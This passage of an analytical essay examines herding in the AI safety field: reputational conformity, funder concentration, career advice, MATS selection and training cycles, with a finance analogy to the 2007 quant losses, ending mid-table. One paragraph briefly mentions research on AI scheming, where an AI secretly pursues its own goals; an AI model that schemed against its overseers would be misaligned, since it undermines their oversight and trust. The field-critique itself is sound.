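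Researchers could also use the timing of news to tell whether organisations are following the evidence or each other, because organisations hear about new evidence and one another's decisions at different times. If leaders who have read a new METR report switch strategy at the same rate whether or not they know what others have decided, the report is probably the cause. If only those who know about the other decisions switch, those decisions had an influence of their own. That influence could come from learning or from pressure to conform, so researchers would also need to ask whether the leaders' private estimates had changed.

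How organisations respond to contrary evidence after a switch can also help show whether they followed each other. In a cascade, the late movers should be quick to reconsider when someone publishes modest contrary evidence, unless they have mistaken the earlier decisions for independent judgements. Leaders who had good evidence of their own should need stronger evidence to change their minds. Their reasons would be easier to compare if they had listed their sources before the contrary evidence appeared, since it is tempting to come up with independent reasons afterwards.

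Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland already keep some records of this kind. Organisations rarely publish similar records about their strategies, so outsiders usually learn that an organisation has crossed a threshold only after it has changed strategy.

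## How do reputation and funding reward staying with the majority?

Leaders may copy other organisations to protect their own reputations. This is called *reputational herding*, and it differs from an informational cascade, in which people follow others because they want to be right. Leaders who herd for reputation follow the majority because being wrong alone would hurt their standing more than being wrong with others. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore valuable information of their own and mimic other managers' investments to protect their standing in the job market. This can be rational for each manager even though it leaves society as a whole worse off.

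### Wrong alone or wrong together

Suppose the leaders of two AI safety organisations decide, one after the other, whether to move from research to policy work. Switching is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each leader is equally likely to be able or less able, and neither knows which they are. An able leader's private evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and a less able leader's is right 50 per cent of the time. Funders and future employers see both choices, later find out whether switching was right, and judge how able each leader is. The leaders care only about that judgement.

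Scharfstein and Stein's key assumption is that able people tend to see the same thing. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through a simple version in which two able leaders always receive the same evidence, because each observes a piece of the same truth, while less able leaders see unrelated noise. If two leaders disagree, then, at least one must be less able.

If observers believe that both leaders follow their own evidence, they will judge the second leader as follows.

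| Second leader's choice | Chance that the second leader is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first | 65% |
| Right, but different from the first | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same as the first | 46% |
| Wrong, and different from the first | 13% |

Suppose the first leader has switched and the second has evidence against switching. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so switching has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the second leader stays put, observers will think there is a 53 per cent chance that this leader is able if staying proves right and a 13 per cent chance if it proves wrong, an average of 33 per cent. Copying the first leader raises the average to 56 per cent, so the second leader copies and keeps the contrary evidence private.

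Observers can also work out that the second leader will copy regardless, in which case they learn nothing from the copying and their estimate stays at 50 per cent. But if they would read a refusal as a sign of contrary evidence, their estimate after a refusal would still average only 33 per cent, so the second leader has no reason to stop copying.

In AI safety, it may take many years to find out who was right, but leaders still face pressure to agree. If observers in the example had to judge before they knew the outcome, they would put the chance that the second leader is able at 60 per cent if the leaders agreed and 33 per cent if they disagreed.

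### How far the result depends on its assumptions

If able leaders' errors were unrelated, the second leader in this example would do equally well by copying or by following the contrary evidence. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires able people's errors to be at least partly correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article, showed that this requirement holds only in special cases, such as when both outcomes start out equally likely.

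Suppose instead that everyone begins by thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that switching is right, and that errors are unrelated. The first leader switches, and the second has contrary evidence. The two signals cancel out again, leaving the chance at 60 per cent. The second leader wants to be seen to have guessed correctly, so switches even if the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit at those odds. Observers reward a correct guess without considering how much was at stake. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with a long enough line of decision-makers, this kind of herding is certain to begin.

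Concern for reputation can occasionally make people reveal more of what they know. Suppose switching has an even chance of being right, and the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A leader who cares about results should then follow the first switch, even with evidence against it. In the case with unrelated errors, a leader who cares only about reputation has no reason to prefer either choice and may as well act on the contrary evidence, so others can learn from it.

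The model also leaves out prizes for coming first. Someone who is behind in a contest can't overtake the leader by making the same choices. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat stock analysts as competitors for "All-star" status and for rank within their own firms. In their data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those ahead to make their later forecasts bolder. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts.

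### Evidence from analysts

Inexperience can also make people more cautious. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings with their later careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and revised their forecasts more often.

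These results fit the reputational model well, though employers may have dismissed some bold analysts for weaknesses that the accuracy measure missed. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) similarly found that analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more likely to make bold forecasts.

The two patterns are compatible. New analysts may usually stay near the consensus because they could lose their jobs, but take more risks when they are already losing a contest. In AI safety, a three-person group that depends on renewing one grant is like the analyst who could be fired, and a founder who needs to attract a first donor may be like the one who is losing. MIRI had about two years of reserves when it broke with its old strategy, so it was more like an established analyst than a new one.

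### Safe topics in science

Researchers face a similar choice between a safe topic and a risky one. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article mentioned both. In articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical.

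These proportions hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Many unexplored links must have been useless, but Foster and colleagues think scientists were still missing opportunities.

Among published articles, riskier ones received more citations. Those with only known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But a risky project is more likely to produce no article. To match a safe project's expected citations, a project on a new link would need to be at least 8.38 / 11.00 = 76 per cent as likely to produce an article, and one on a new chemical at least 65 per cent. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, but could not check because their data did not include failed projects. They suggested that scientists take these risks partly in the hope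 of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry did introduce more new links and chemicals than other scientists.

Safe work is often useful and sometimes leads to major discoveries. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) gives Alexander Fleming's work on penicillin as an example. It also cites an argument that research on existential risk needs especially innovative methods. If so, a bias towards safe topics would do more harm in AI safety than in most fields.

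A leading scientist can discourage newcomers without doing anything to keep them out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of articles by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. After five years, the rise was large enough to offset the fall.

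Most of the growth came from people who had previously worked in other subfields. Their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and drew more on newer ideas and less on the star's work, though they seldom overturned it. The stars do not seem to have deliberately blocked these outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that evaluated grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent.

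The increase looked smaller in tight-knit subfields, where the star's collaborators could keep up the barriers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. AI safety is much younger than most of biomedicine and has been growing fast, so a prominent researcher may deter fewer newcomers there. The field's small size could have the opposite effect, because a dissenter has fewer places to go.

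### Which majority?

Until quite recently, most academics regarded AI safety's concern with existential risk as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Early members of the field accepted a worse reputation among academics. But whether they got their next job or grant increasingly depended on the opinions of a small group of like-minded people, and someone can disagree with most of the world while staying close to that group's consensus.

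The article describes how the field built its own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. Many researchers post first on LessWrong or preprint sites. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, authors must gain the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. In the Bay Area, colleagues, funders and friends often live and work near one another. Transformer argues that in such a setting, groupthink can pass for truth and a few ideas can come to dominate.

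The main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers ignored academic venues and reinvented existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less conspiratorial explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

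However, a topic's popularity is weak evidence of herding. Interpretability may have grown because it had produced promising results, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so at least one large laboratory was willing to move away from a popular topic. Transformer also reports a more specific concern about studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers pointed out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. The group feared that these authors might read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some researchers who tried to teach language to apes had done 50 years earlier.

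Researchers have good reasons to share their work on forums instead of through peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years outside the field. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, partly because overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Transformer acknowledges that forum discussions are often fast, detailed and in good faith, and its interviewees thought people generally handled conflicts of interest honestly.

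These are better reasons for avoiding journals than for avoiding outsiders. A researcher could post a paper today and ask a sceptical academic from another field to comment on it the same week. But that takes effort, and the sceptic's opinion may have little effect on the researcher's next job.

### What companies allow researchers to say

The pressure to conform works differently at AI companies, where researchers need permission to publish. From about 2022, OpenAI and Google DeepMind restricted what their staff could release, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee described a large review system in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. Researchers who expected to be refused permission could choose another project.

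This filter can lead outside researchers to make the same error even if they work independently. The former employee said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If so, everyone who relies on the published work receives evidence biased in the same direction. Friends at different organisations also share some unpublished evidence, which helps those who hear it but makes their judgements less independent.

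Academics have more freedom but much less money and computing power. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Even researchers at universities or nonprofits may avoid criticizing a company that could be a future employer. This would be hard to detect because the criticism would never appear.

### Who pays for AI safety?

For most of the field's history, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mattered far more than any other funder. It increased its annual spending on technical safety from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The growth was uneven, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI accounted for most of the $43.2 million it spent in 2017.

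In November 2025 the organisation changed its name and divided its work into 13 funds that accept money from several donors. It had been built around one main donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation still supplied around 70 per cent of the funding in Manifund's 2025 table. With a share that large, the effective number of funders can't be much above two, however many small ones there are. If the share falls to just over half in 2026, as forecast in the table, the limit rises to a little under four.

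Governments became major funders from 2023. Of the roughly $764 million in itemised grants between 2005 and mid-2026, about $309 million came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the British research agency ARIA, and public programmes in Canada, the United States and Australia. The itemised list overstates governments' share because it leaves out donors' annual totals and includes public budgets that will take years to spend. Investors, who expect a return, have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

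When the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, the number of funds stayed the same, but more people may have ended up making separate judgements because some of the old managers planned to move to other funds.

The next large source of funding may be Anthropic's staff and founders. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, a $6 billion share sale has let some employees turn stock into cash, and a public listing would let many more do so. Many of them have long been close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and already shapes much of the field's funding.

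### What the critics say, and the funder's reply

Critics of Open Philanthropy argued that it rewarded people for conforming. One listed many of the researchers and writers who had shaped the field and guessed that almost none could still get its funding for the work they thought most important. This critic said that people who made strange or politically awkward statements received less money, so nobody had to order applicants to conform. Another critic described a culture in which people were expected to check with others before acting, and thought the funder had steered too many people towards evaluations and voluntary company commitments.

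The first critic presented much of this as speculation, and the list was partly wrong. Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center, one of the organisations on the list, and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker said it would do so again. The critic also said that the center and METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to prevent conflicts of interest. This protected their independence from the largest funder, but they then took up a large part of the money available from other funders.

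The grantmaker, who worked on AI governance and policy, described the funder differently, saying that its staff often disagreed and had never chosen grants by majority vote. The grantmaker personally thought that superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it under anything like current conditions, and encouraged people who held this view more confidently to argue for it loudly. A colleague had also collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies in public. The list was a convenience sample, and two people on it turned out not to be grantees, so it shows that criticism was possible but not how many people kept quiet. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, is another example.

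The sharpest disagreement was about political variety. Critics said that the funder avoided policy groups on the American right, and that this would push organisations towards the Democrats. The grantmaker confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right donor for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. But the team recommended such work to other donors, and the grantmaker said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. After years of searching, the team had found only a few proposals it thought good enough.

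Both accounts could be true. If founders believe the main funder dislikes a kind of work, few will spend years preparing for it, so a grantmaker who later looks for proposals will find very few. A call for applications may not fix this quickly, because people need time to build contacts and experience.

### Do more funders mean more independent judgements?

The solution for right-of-centre groups also shows why counting donors can mislead. Another donor may pay for a grant that Good Ventures would not, and this protects the grantee from one family's preferences. But if the same team advises both donors, its mistakes about what works will affect both donors' grants. The multi-donor funds at Coefficient Giving have the same limitation.

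Funders with separate staff may still think alike. The leader of one policy group that had relied on such grants checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five main funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the grantmakers appeared to have experience of grantmaking outside effective altruism. The leader, a disappointed grantee, may be biased, and people with a shared background don't necessarily make the same mistakes. But if the five funders' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their combined judgement would be only as reliable as that of about 1.7 independent funders.

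Government money probably adds more independence, because ministers answer to voters and have their own political motives. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, it followed a government's priorities rather than a philanthropist's. But governments recruit from the same small pool of people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later led safety work at the American institute.

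Thousands of Anthropic employees with different opinions could donate, and some may support the company's critics. But they would all share a financial interest. Organisations that test Anthropic's models or improve its safety methods are compatible with its growth, while a group that wants to stop companies from building such models threatens the value of the donors' shares. Donors could sincerely judge the first kind of work to be better and still fund very little of the second. People who doubted Anthropic's approach may also never have joined, so its staff would have had similar views even before they owned shares.

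Coefficient Giving also has some connection to this interest. Its critics point out that Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic and that people at the two organisations are friends. A donor who sells all their Anthropic shares before giving has less to lose from criticism of the company, but may keep the same friends and advisers.

One critic proposed checking within five years whether wealth from Anthropic supplies more than 40 per cent of nonprofit funding, and whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies have grown more slowly than others. Slower growth would not prove that donors were protecting the company, because they might have had good reasons to think those groups' work was weak. A more worrying sign would be if organisations became less willing to publish findings against Anthropic after they began to depend on its staff for money.

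## Do career advice and training programmes amplify a pivot?

Career advice and training programmes can spread a pivot well beyond the organisations that began it by influencing what newcomers learn. People who have not yet joined AI safety have no reputation in the field to protect and no grant to renew, but they still have to choose what to study. When a career adviser ranks a kind of work higher, some readers start to retrain for it. Training programmes take on more mentors in the same area. Trainees finish months or years later with skills and contacts suited to that work, whether or not the reasons for the new ranking still hold, and some of them go on to become mentors.

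The calendar of MATS, the largest training programme for technical AI safety research, illustrates the delay. Applications for its winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the cohort finishes on 10 April 2027. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants got one. Someone who applied because of a startling AI result in the summer of 2026 could therefore still be in training in the spring of 2028.

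Former fellows helped to found the evaluator Apollo Research, which MATS now lists among the organisations that supply its mentors. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg treats each project that a fellowship offers as a bet on what the next researchers should work on.

### An adviser changes its focus

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In early 2025 it decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons. AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do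 so while there was time.

The change affected some programmes more than others. Writers set a much higher bar for new articles unrelated to AGI, because each one would take time away from an article about AGI. The job board kept listing other roles, which took few resources, but gave AI roles more prominence. Old articles stayed online, and in September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still included factory farming, global health and climate change.

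Many readers regretted losing a broad adviser. One told 80,000 Hours that smaller projects could not soon replace a service that had been refined for thirteen years and had a trusted name, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI. The same reader argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed its nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, even if they doubted the timelines. A student who had moved from medicine to biosecurity with help from 80,000 Hours thought it should have warned other advisers in advance so that they could fill the gap.

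80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website, but it still had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site did not reflect how urgent it believed AI to be. It added that work on nuclear and biological risks would remain in scope where it helped AI go better. Another reader welcomed the announcement as an honest account of priorities that influential organisations had held for years.

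Honesty is a good reason for an adviser to publish its real views. But a specialist adviser will hear less from people who doubt its main premise, and those people may be the first to notice if the premise is wrong. 80,000 Hours (2026) still called itself cause-neutral in May 2026, meaning it would change its focus if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem.

80,000 Hours has already revised part of the premise for its new focus. Its original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible, but after January 2026 it replaced this with "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the new focus, which is reasonable because a delay of a few years hardly weakens the case for working on AI. The delay matters more to someone choosing between a doctorate and a job that starts next month. By November, several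 prominent forecasters had moved their own dates to 2027, so the timelines that motivate a long course of training can change more than once before it ends.

Within AI, the advice is fairly varied. The same careers list includes governance, technical research, fieldbuilding, security and hardware. However, 80,000 Hours also suggested that people in any area consider work that produces results sooner. An adviser can therefore recommend all five kinds of work while giving everyone the same assumption about how much time is left.

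### How many people did the advice move?

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours has an audience far larger than the AI safety field. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of that year, or about 500 subscribers for every full-time equivalent in AI safety in 2025. The first long film on its new video channel, about a small group's forecast called *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

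It is much harder to say how many of them changed their plans as a result. Applications for one-to-one advice rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, before the change of focus. ChatGPT and the $4.8 million that 80,000 Hours spent on paid marketing over two and a half years may both have contributed to the rise. Over the same period, the number of advice calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317.

Job placement figures come closer to measuring influence. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports a survey of 91 employers that found about 181 new placements from the job board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about 21 per cent of the top candidates came from the board. The board also sends people to training programmes, including MATS and the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in the US government. But many of these candidates might have found the same openings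 elsewhere.

The headhunting service allows a stricter test, because its staff try to work out whether each search made a difference. 80,000 Hours had carried out 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which its efforts had some effect, or about one for every 20 searches. Later hires may raise that number. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged in August 2026 that roughly half the people hired for the roles it ran searches for had never been in its database, which suggests that a large part of the field recruits without it.

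Training programmes face the same problem of separating influence from selection. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 per cent of 72 respondents from the first four cohorts were working on alignment. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. MATS now puts the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80 per cent. Even a perfect count would not show how many would have entered the field without the programme, since people who apply for a full-time fellowship have usually already decided to enter it.

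When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The survey attracted mainly engaged and successful alumni, but their answers suggest that a fellowship partly certifies people who were already capable. A fairer test would follow the roughly 120 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. If most of the waitlisted people who never got a place were doing similar work to the fellows three years later, MATS would have changed fewer careers than its alumni figures imply.

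### What MATS selects for

About 2,200 people applied for that summer cohort and roughly one in 18 received an offer, according to an internal analysis by MATS (2026). MATS has since moved from two to three cohorts a year. If each takes about 120 fellows, it will train about 360 people a year, almost a third of the field's estimated size in 2025.

Two of the five MATS tracks in summer 2026 dealt with governance, one covering policy and strategy and the other technical governance. The remaining tracks were empirical research, theory and computing infrastructure. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. This fits the field's general move away from theory, but the track names don't show how many fellows each track takes.

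Other programmes have a clearer purpose. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists governance fellowships at GovAI, a BlueDot course on governing the most advanced AI, and a short programme in Washington for technical people who want to move into policy. Such programmes can move people between strategies even if no organisation announces a pivot.

MATS's selection method may matter as much as its tracks. Each research group used to review its own applicants. In summer 2026 a language model scored applicants first, and only about 600 went on to apply to particular groups. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the work they had applied for. A research score of 80 out of 100 would then add 24 points to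 the total, compared with 40 for an applicant with directly relevant experience.

This helps mentors find people who can start quickly. It also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, although their mistakes are less likely to match those of people already in the field. Because every mentor on the track chooses from the same filtered pool, a flaw in the scoring would affect all of them. MATS found that application data explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Those results cover only people who were admitted, so the scores may still help rule out weak candidates.

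Mentors preserve some variety in the final selection. Interpretability groups gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while AI control groups preferred software engineering and soft skills.

### How a shortage becomes a surplus

Supply can overshoot when it responds to demand after a delay. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a supply and demand graph. In the 1970s Richard Freeman used the cobweb model to explain swings in the American market for new engineers. High starting salaries drew students into engineering courses. When the larger classes graduated about four years later, they pushed starting salaries down, fewer students enrolled, and the next shortage began to build.

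Suppose governance organisations suddenly need 200 new staff a year, but year-long training programmes produce only 100 graduates. People can see the unfilled jobs but not how many others are responding, so each unfilled job attracts 1.5 additional trainees. When graduates outnumber jobs, enrolment falls by 1.5 trainees for each surplus graduate.

| Year | Jobs | Graduates | Unfilled jobs (or surplus graduates) | Change in next year's class |
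|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 unfilled | +150 |
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 50 surplus | −75 |
| 3 | 200 | 175 | 25 unfilled | +38 |
| 4 | 200 | 213 | 13 surplus | −19 |

If each unfilled job attracts k additional trainees, each year's gap is (1 − k) times the one before. With k = 1.5, the gap halves each year and alternates between shortage and surplus. With k = 1, the shortage would end after one year without creating a surplus, and with any k above 2 the swings would keep growing. Longer training also worsens the swings. If training took two years, two classes of 250 would enrol before anyone saw the first surplus.

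Suppose the pivot was a mistake, and by the second year organisations need only 100 new staff again. The 250 graduates still arrive, and 150 of them have no job to go to. Training can therefore amplify an error even after the organisations that made it have corrected it.

Real students may be less short-sighted. The economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen later found signs that engineering students try to anticipate future demand. AI safety also differs from engineering because the number of jobs depends more on funders than on salaries. A funder that sees many good candidates without work may fund more jobs. That would employ the surplus candidates and reward people for training, but it would also make the mistake larger if the original pivot was one.

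### Who pays for failed attempts?

Advisers learn about successes more easily than failures, because someone who applied and gave up has little reason to report back. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found openings through its job board in 2024 and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. Visitors clicked on vacancies 961,519 times that year, though not every click leads to an application.

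In October 2025 Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, built a model of this problem. It begins with a software engineer in their mid-thirties who donates to charity and is considering six months off work to look for a job in AI safety. The search is worthwhile to them if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that one application succeeds, V is the total value they place on getting the job, including the good it would do, and c is the cost of searching per application. Suppose V is $180,000 and c is $2,000. The engineer breaks even when p is 1.1 per cent, and at that rate ten applications have only an 11 per cent chance of producing an offer. It can be rational to make an attempt that will probably fail. The real chance may be lower still, because someone who is a poor fit for one job is often a poor fit for the next.

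The calculation differs for the field as a whole, because a new applicant helps only if they are better than whoever would otherwise have got the job. The value of a larger pool so depends on how much better the best applicants are than the rest. The table shows this value for 100 jobs, assuming the average applicant would do $100,000 worth of good in one of them, employers always pick the best people, and each attempt costs $10,000 in lost donations and other useful work.

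| Share of all applicants' potential impact that comes from the best 1% | Number of applicants that does the most good |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 22% | about 30,000 |

The first row uses an exponential distribution of impact, and the others use Pareto distributions, in which exceptional people are more common. The average applicant is equally good in all three rows. An adviser who could observe everything except the very best applicants therefore could not tell whether 10,000 applicants was far too many or far too few.

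In one of MacKinlay's examples, which uses illustrative figures, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would apply. Each failed attempt costs the field $18,000 in lost donations, while an additional application costs the applicant only $690. Advisers have even less reason to limit recruitment, since 80,000 Hours says most of its programmes can serve an extra user at almost no cost. The organisation also assumes that a few people often account for much of the impact in the most important areas. If so, wide recruitment can be right for the field, even though unsuccessful applicants bear the cost of applying.

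The model's assumption that applicants can't see the competition is only partly right. Several programmes' acceptance rates are public, and Larkin cites estimates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and about 1.6 per cent for Anthropic's fellowship, but applicants can't see where they would rank. The model also assumes that employers always pick the best people, but MATS's trouble predicting mentors' ratings suggests that they don't. Worse selection reduces the benefit of a large pool, which strengthens MacKinlay's warning.

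Other assumptions exaggerate the harm. Many people can apply before they leave a job, as MacKinlay himself recommends, and early-career applicants usually have less to lose. People who get into MATS receive $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. The number of jobs isn't fixed either. About one in ten MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team, and a new organisation may hire several people who would otherwise have missed out on a job. The model gives advisers a strong reason to track failed attempts, but it doesn't show that AI safety has too many applicants.

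### Too many applicants and too few people

MATS calls reducing the risks of powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, and field leaders surveyed in February 2026 also saw talent as the main constraint. This is hard to reconcile with 18 applicants for every place. The forum discussion *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes the observation that organisations can appoint only the top 1 per cent of applicants. When 80,000 Hours automated part of its headhunting in 2025, it found that the main limit on the service was the number of high-impact roles.

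Both sides may be describing the same market, since an organisation can reject 200 applicants and still find no one who could lead a research team or draft a bill. Extra beginners will not fill those roles quickly, especially if the experienced people who could train them are scarce. The job board survey fits this account. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, as in 2024, but 80,000 Hours found that employers were getting more low-quality candidates.

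Training programmes have an interest in describing the problem as a lack of talent, and rejected applicants have an interest in describing it as a lack of jobs. Better evidence would come from asking employers how long their posts stay empty and whether they would hire their second-choice candidate if they had the money. If most said yes, the field would be short of funding or managers, and training more people would mainly add to the number of applicants waiting for jobs. If most said no, the field would be short of talent, but only in the skills those employers were looking for.

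### Why newcomers can make a pivot safer

When a field needs to change direction, newcomers are the easiest people to redirect because they have no research team to break up and few specialised skills to abandon. Suppose a field of 1,000 people gains 200 newcomers a year and sends all of them into a new strategy. After two years the new strategy has 400 of the 1,400 people, or 29 per cent, and every existing project still has its staff. If the new strategy then looks like a mistake, the next 200 newcomers can go elsewhere. MIRI's pivot, by comparison, broke up an established team.

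The growth of governance work after 2023 came closer to this pattern, since most of the people who took it up seem to have been newcomers. If so, career advice and training would have made the change larger without making it more destructive. But this advantage lasts only until the newcomers specialise. The 400 people in the example will soon do so, and each will then lose as much by moving as one of the original 1,000 would.

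Programmes can also use their places to add variety. MATS alumni founded Timaeus and Simplex, two research groups that take unusually mathematical approaches to understanding AI models. MATS has also opened a residency for researchers with their own long-term agendas. Larkin reports that the residency lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people a year. That intake is small compared with 360 fellows, but giving eight of the places to agent foundations researchers would be enough to double the 2025 headcount in that area.

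## What do crowded trades in finance teach about crowded research?

*Crowding* occurs when so many actors hold the same position that returns fall and they do damage if they all leave at once. It could happen in AI safety if advisers, training programmes and funders kept sending people into a strategy after others had taken its best opportunities. Nobody has measured the returns on safety research well enough to observe crowding there directly. Finance has better records, because share prices are public and many funds report their results. One of its clearest cases of crowding took place within one week in August 2007.

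### The quant losses of August 2007

The losses were at quantitative hedge funds, which used computer models to buy hundreds of shares and bet against hundreds of others. The two sides were about equal in value, so a rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected the funds. But in the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable funds suffered record losses. By the following week, the press was reporting losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month so far.

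Because the funds kept their positions secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, so it made money when those price moves reversed.

This strategy had been getting less profitable for years. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.57 per cent in 1998 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. Over the same period, the assets of hedge funds in the two most relevant categories grew to more than $160 billion. More competition was probably one reason for the decline, though better trading technology and calmer markets also contributed.

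Hedge funds typically made up for falling returns by borrowing more. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, the simulated strategy needed positions worth almost nine times its own capital, up from twice.

Borrowing on this scale can turn a small loss into a forced sale. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money buys $400 million of shares and bets against another $400 million, so its positions are worth eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 2.5 per cent and the shares it bet against rise by 2.5 per cent, it loses $20 million. Its positions still total $800 million, but that is now ten times its remaining $80 million. If its lenders allow no more than eight times, it must close $160 million of positions, a fifth of the total. Had its positions started at twice its capital, the fund would have lost $5 million and needed to close $10 million to return to that ratio.

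A fund closes its positions by selling shares that have fallen and buying back shares that have risen. This pushes the fallen shares lower and the risen shares higher, so every fund with similar positions loses money too.

Khandani and Lo think this happened in August 2007. They think it began when a large investor, perhaps a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies, lost money on American sub-prime mortgages and quickly sold a portfolio of unrelated shares to raise cash or reduce its risk. The timing fits, because many managers would have finished adding up their July losses in early August. On 7 and 8 August the simulated strategy lost heavily, although the main American share index rose on both days.

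Other funds then cut their positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Each was acting prudently, but together they caused further losses on 9 August. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August.

| Return of the simulated strategy | Positions worth twice its capital | Positions worth eight times its capital |
|---|---|---|
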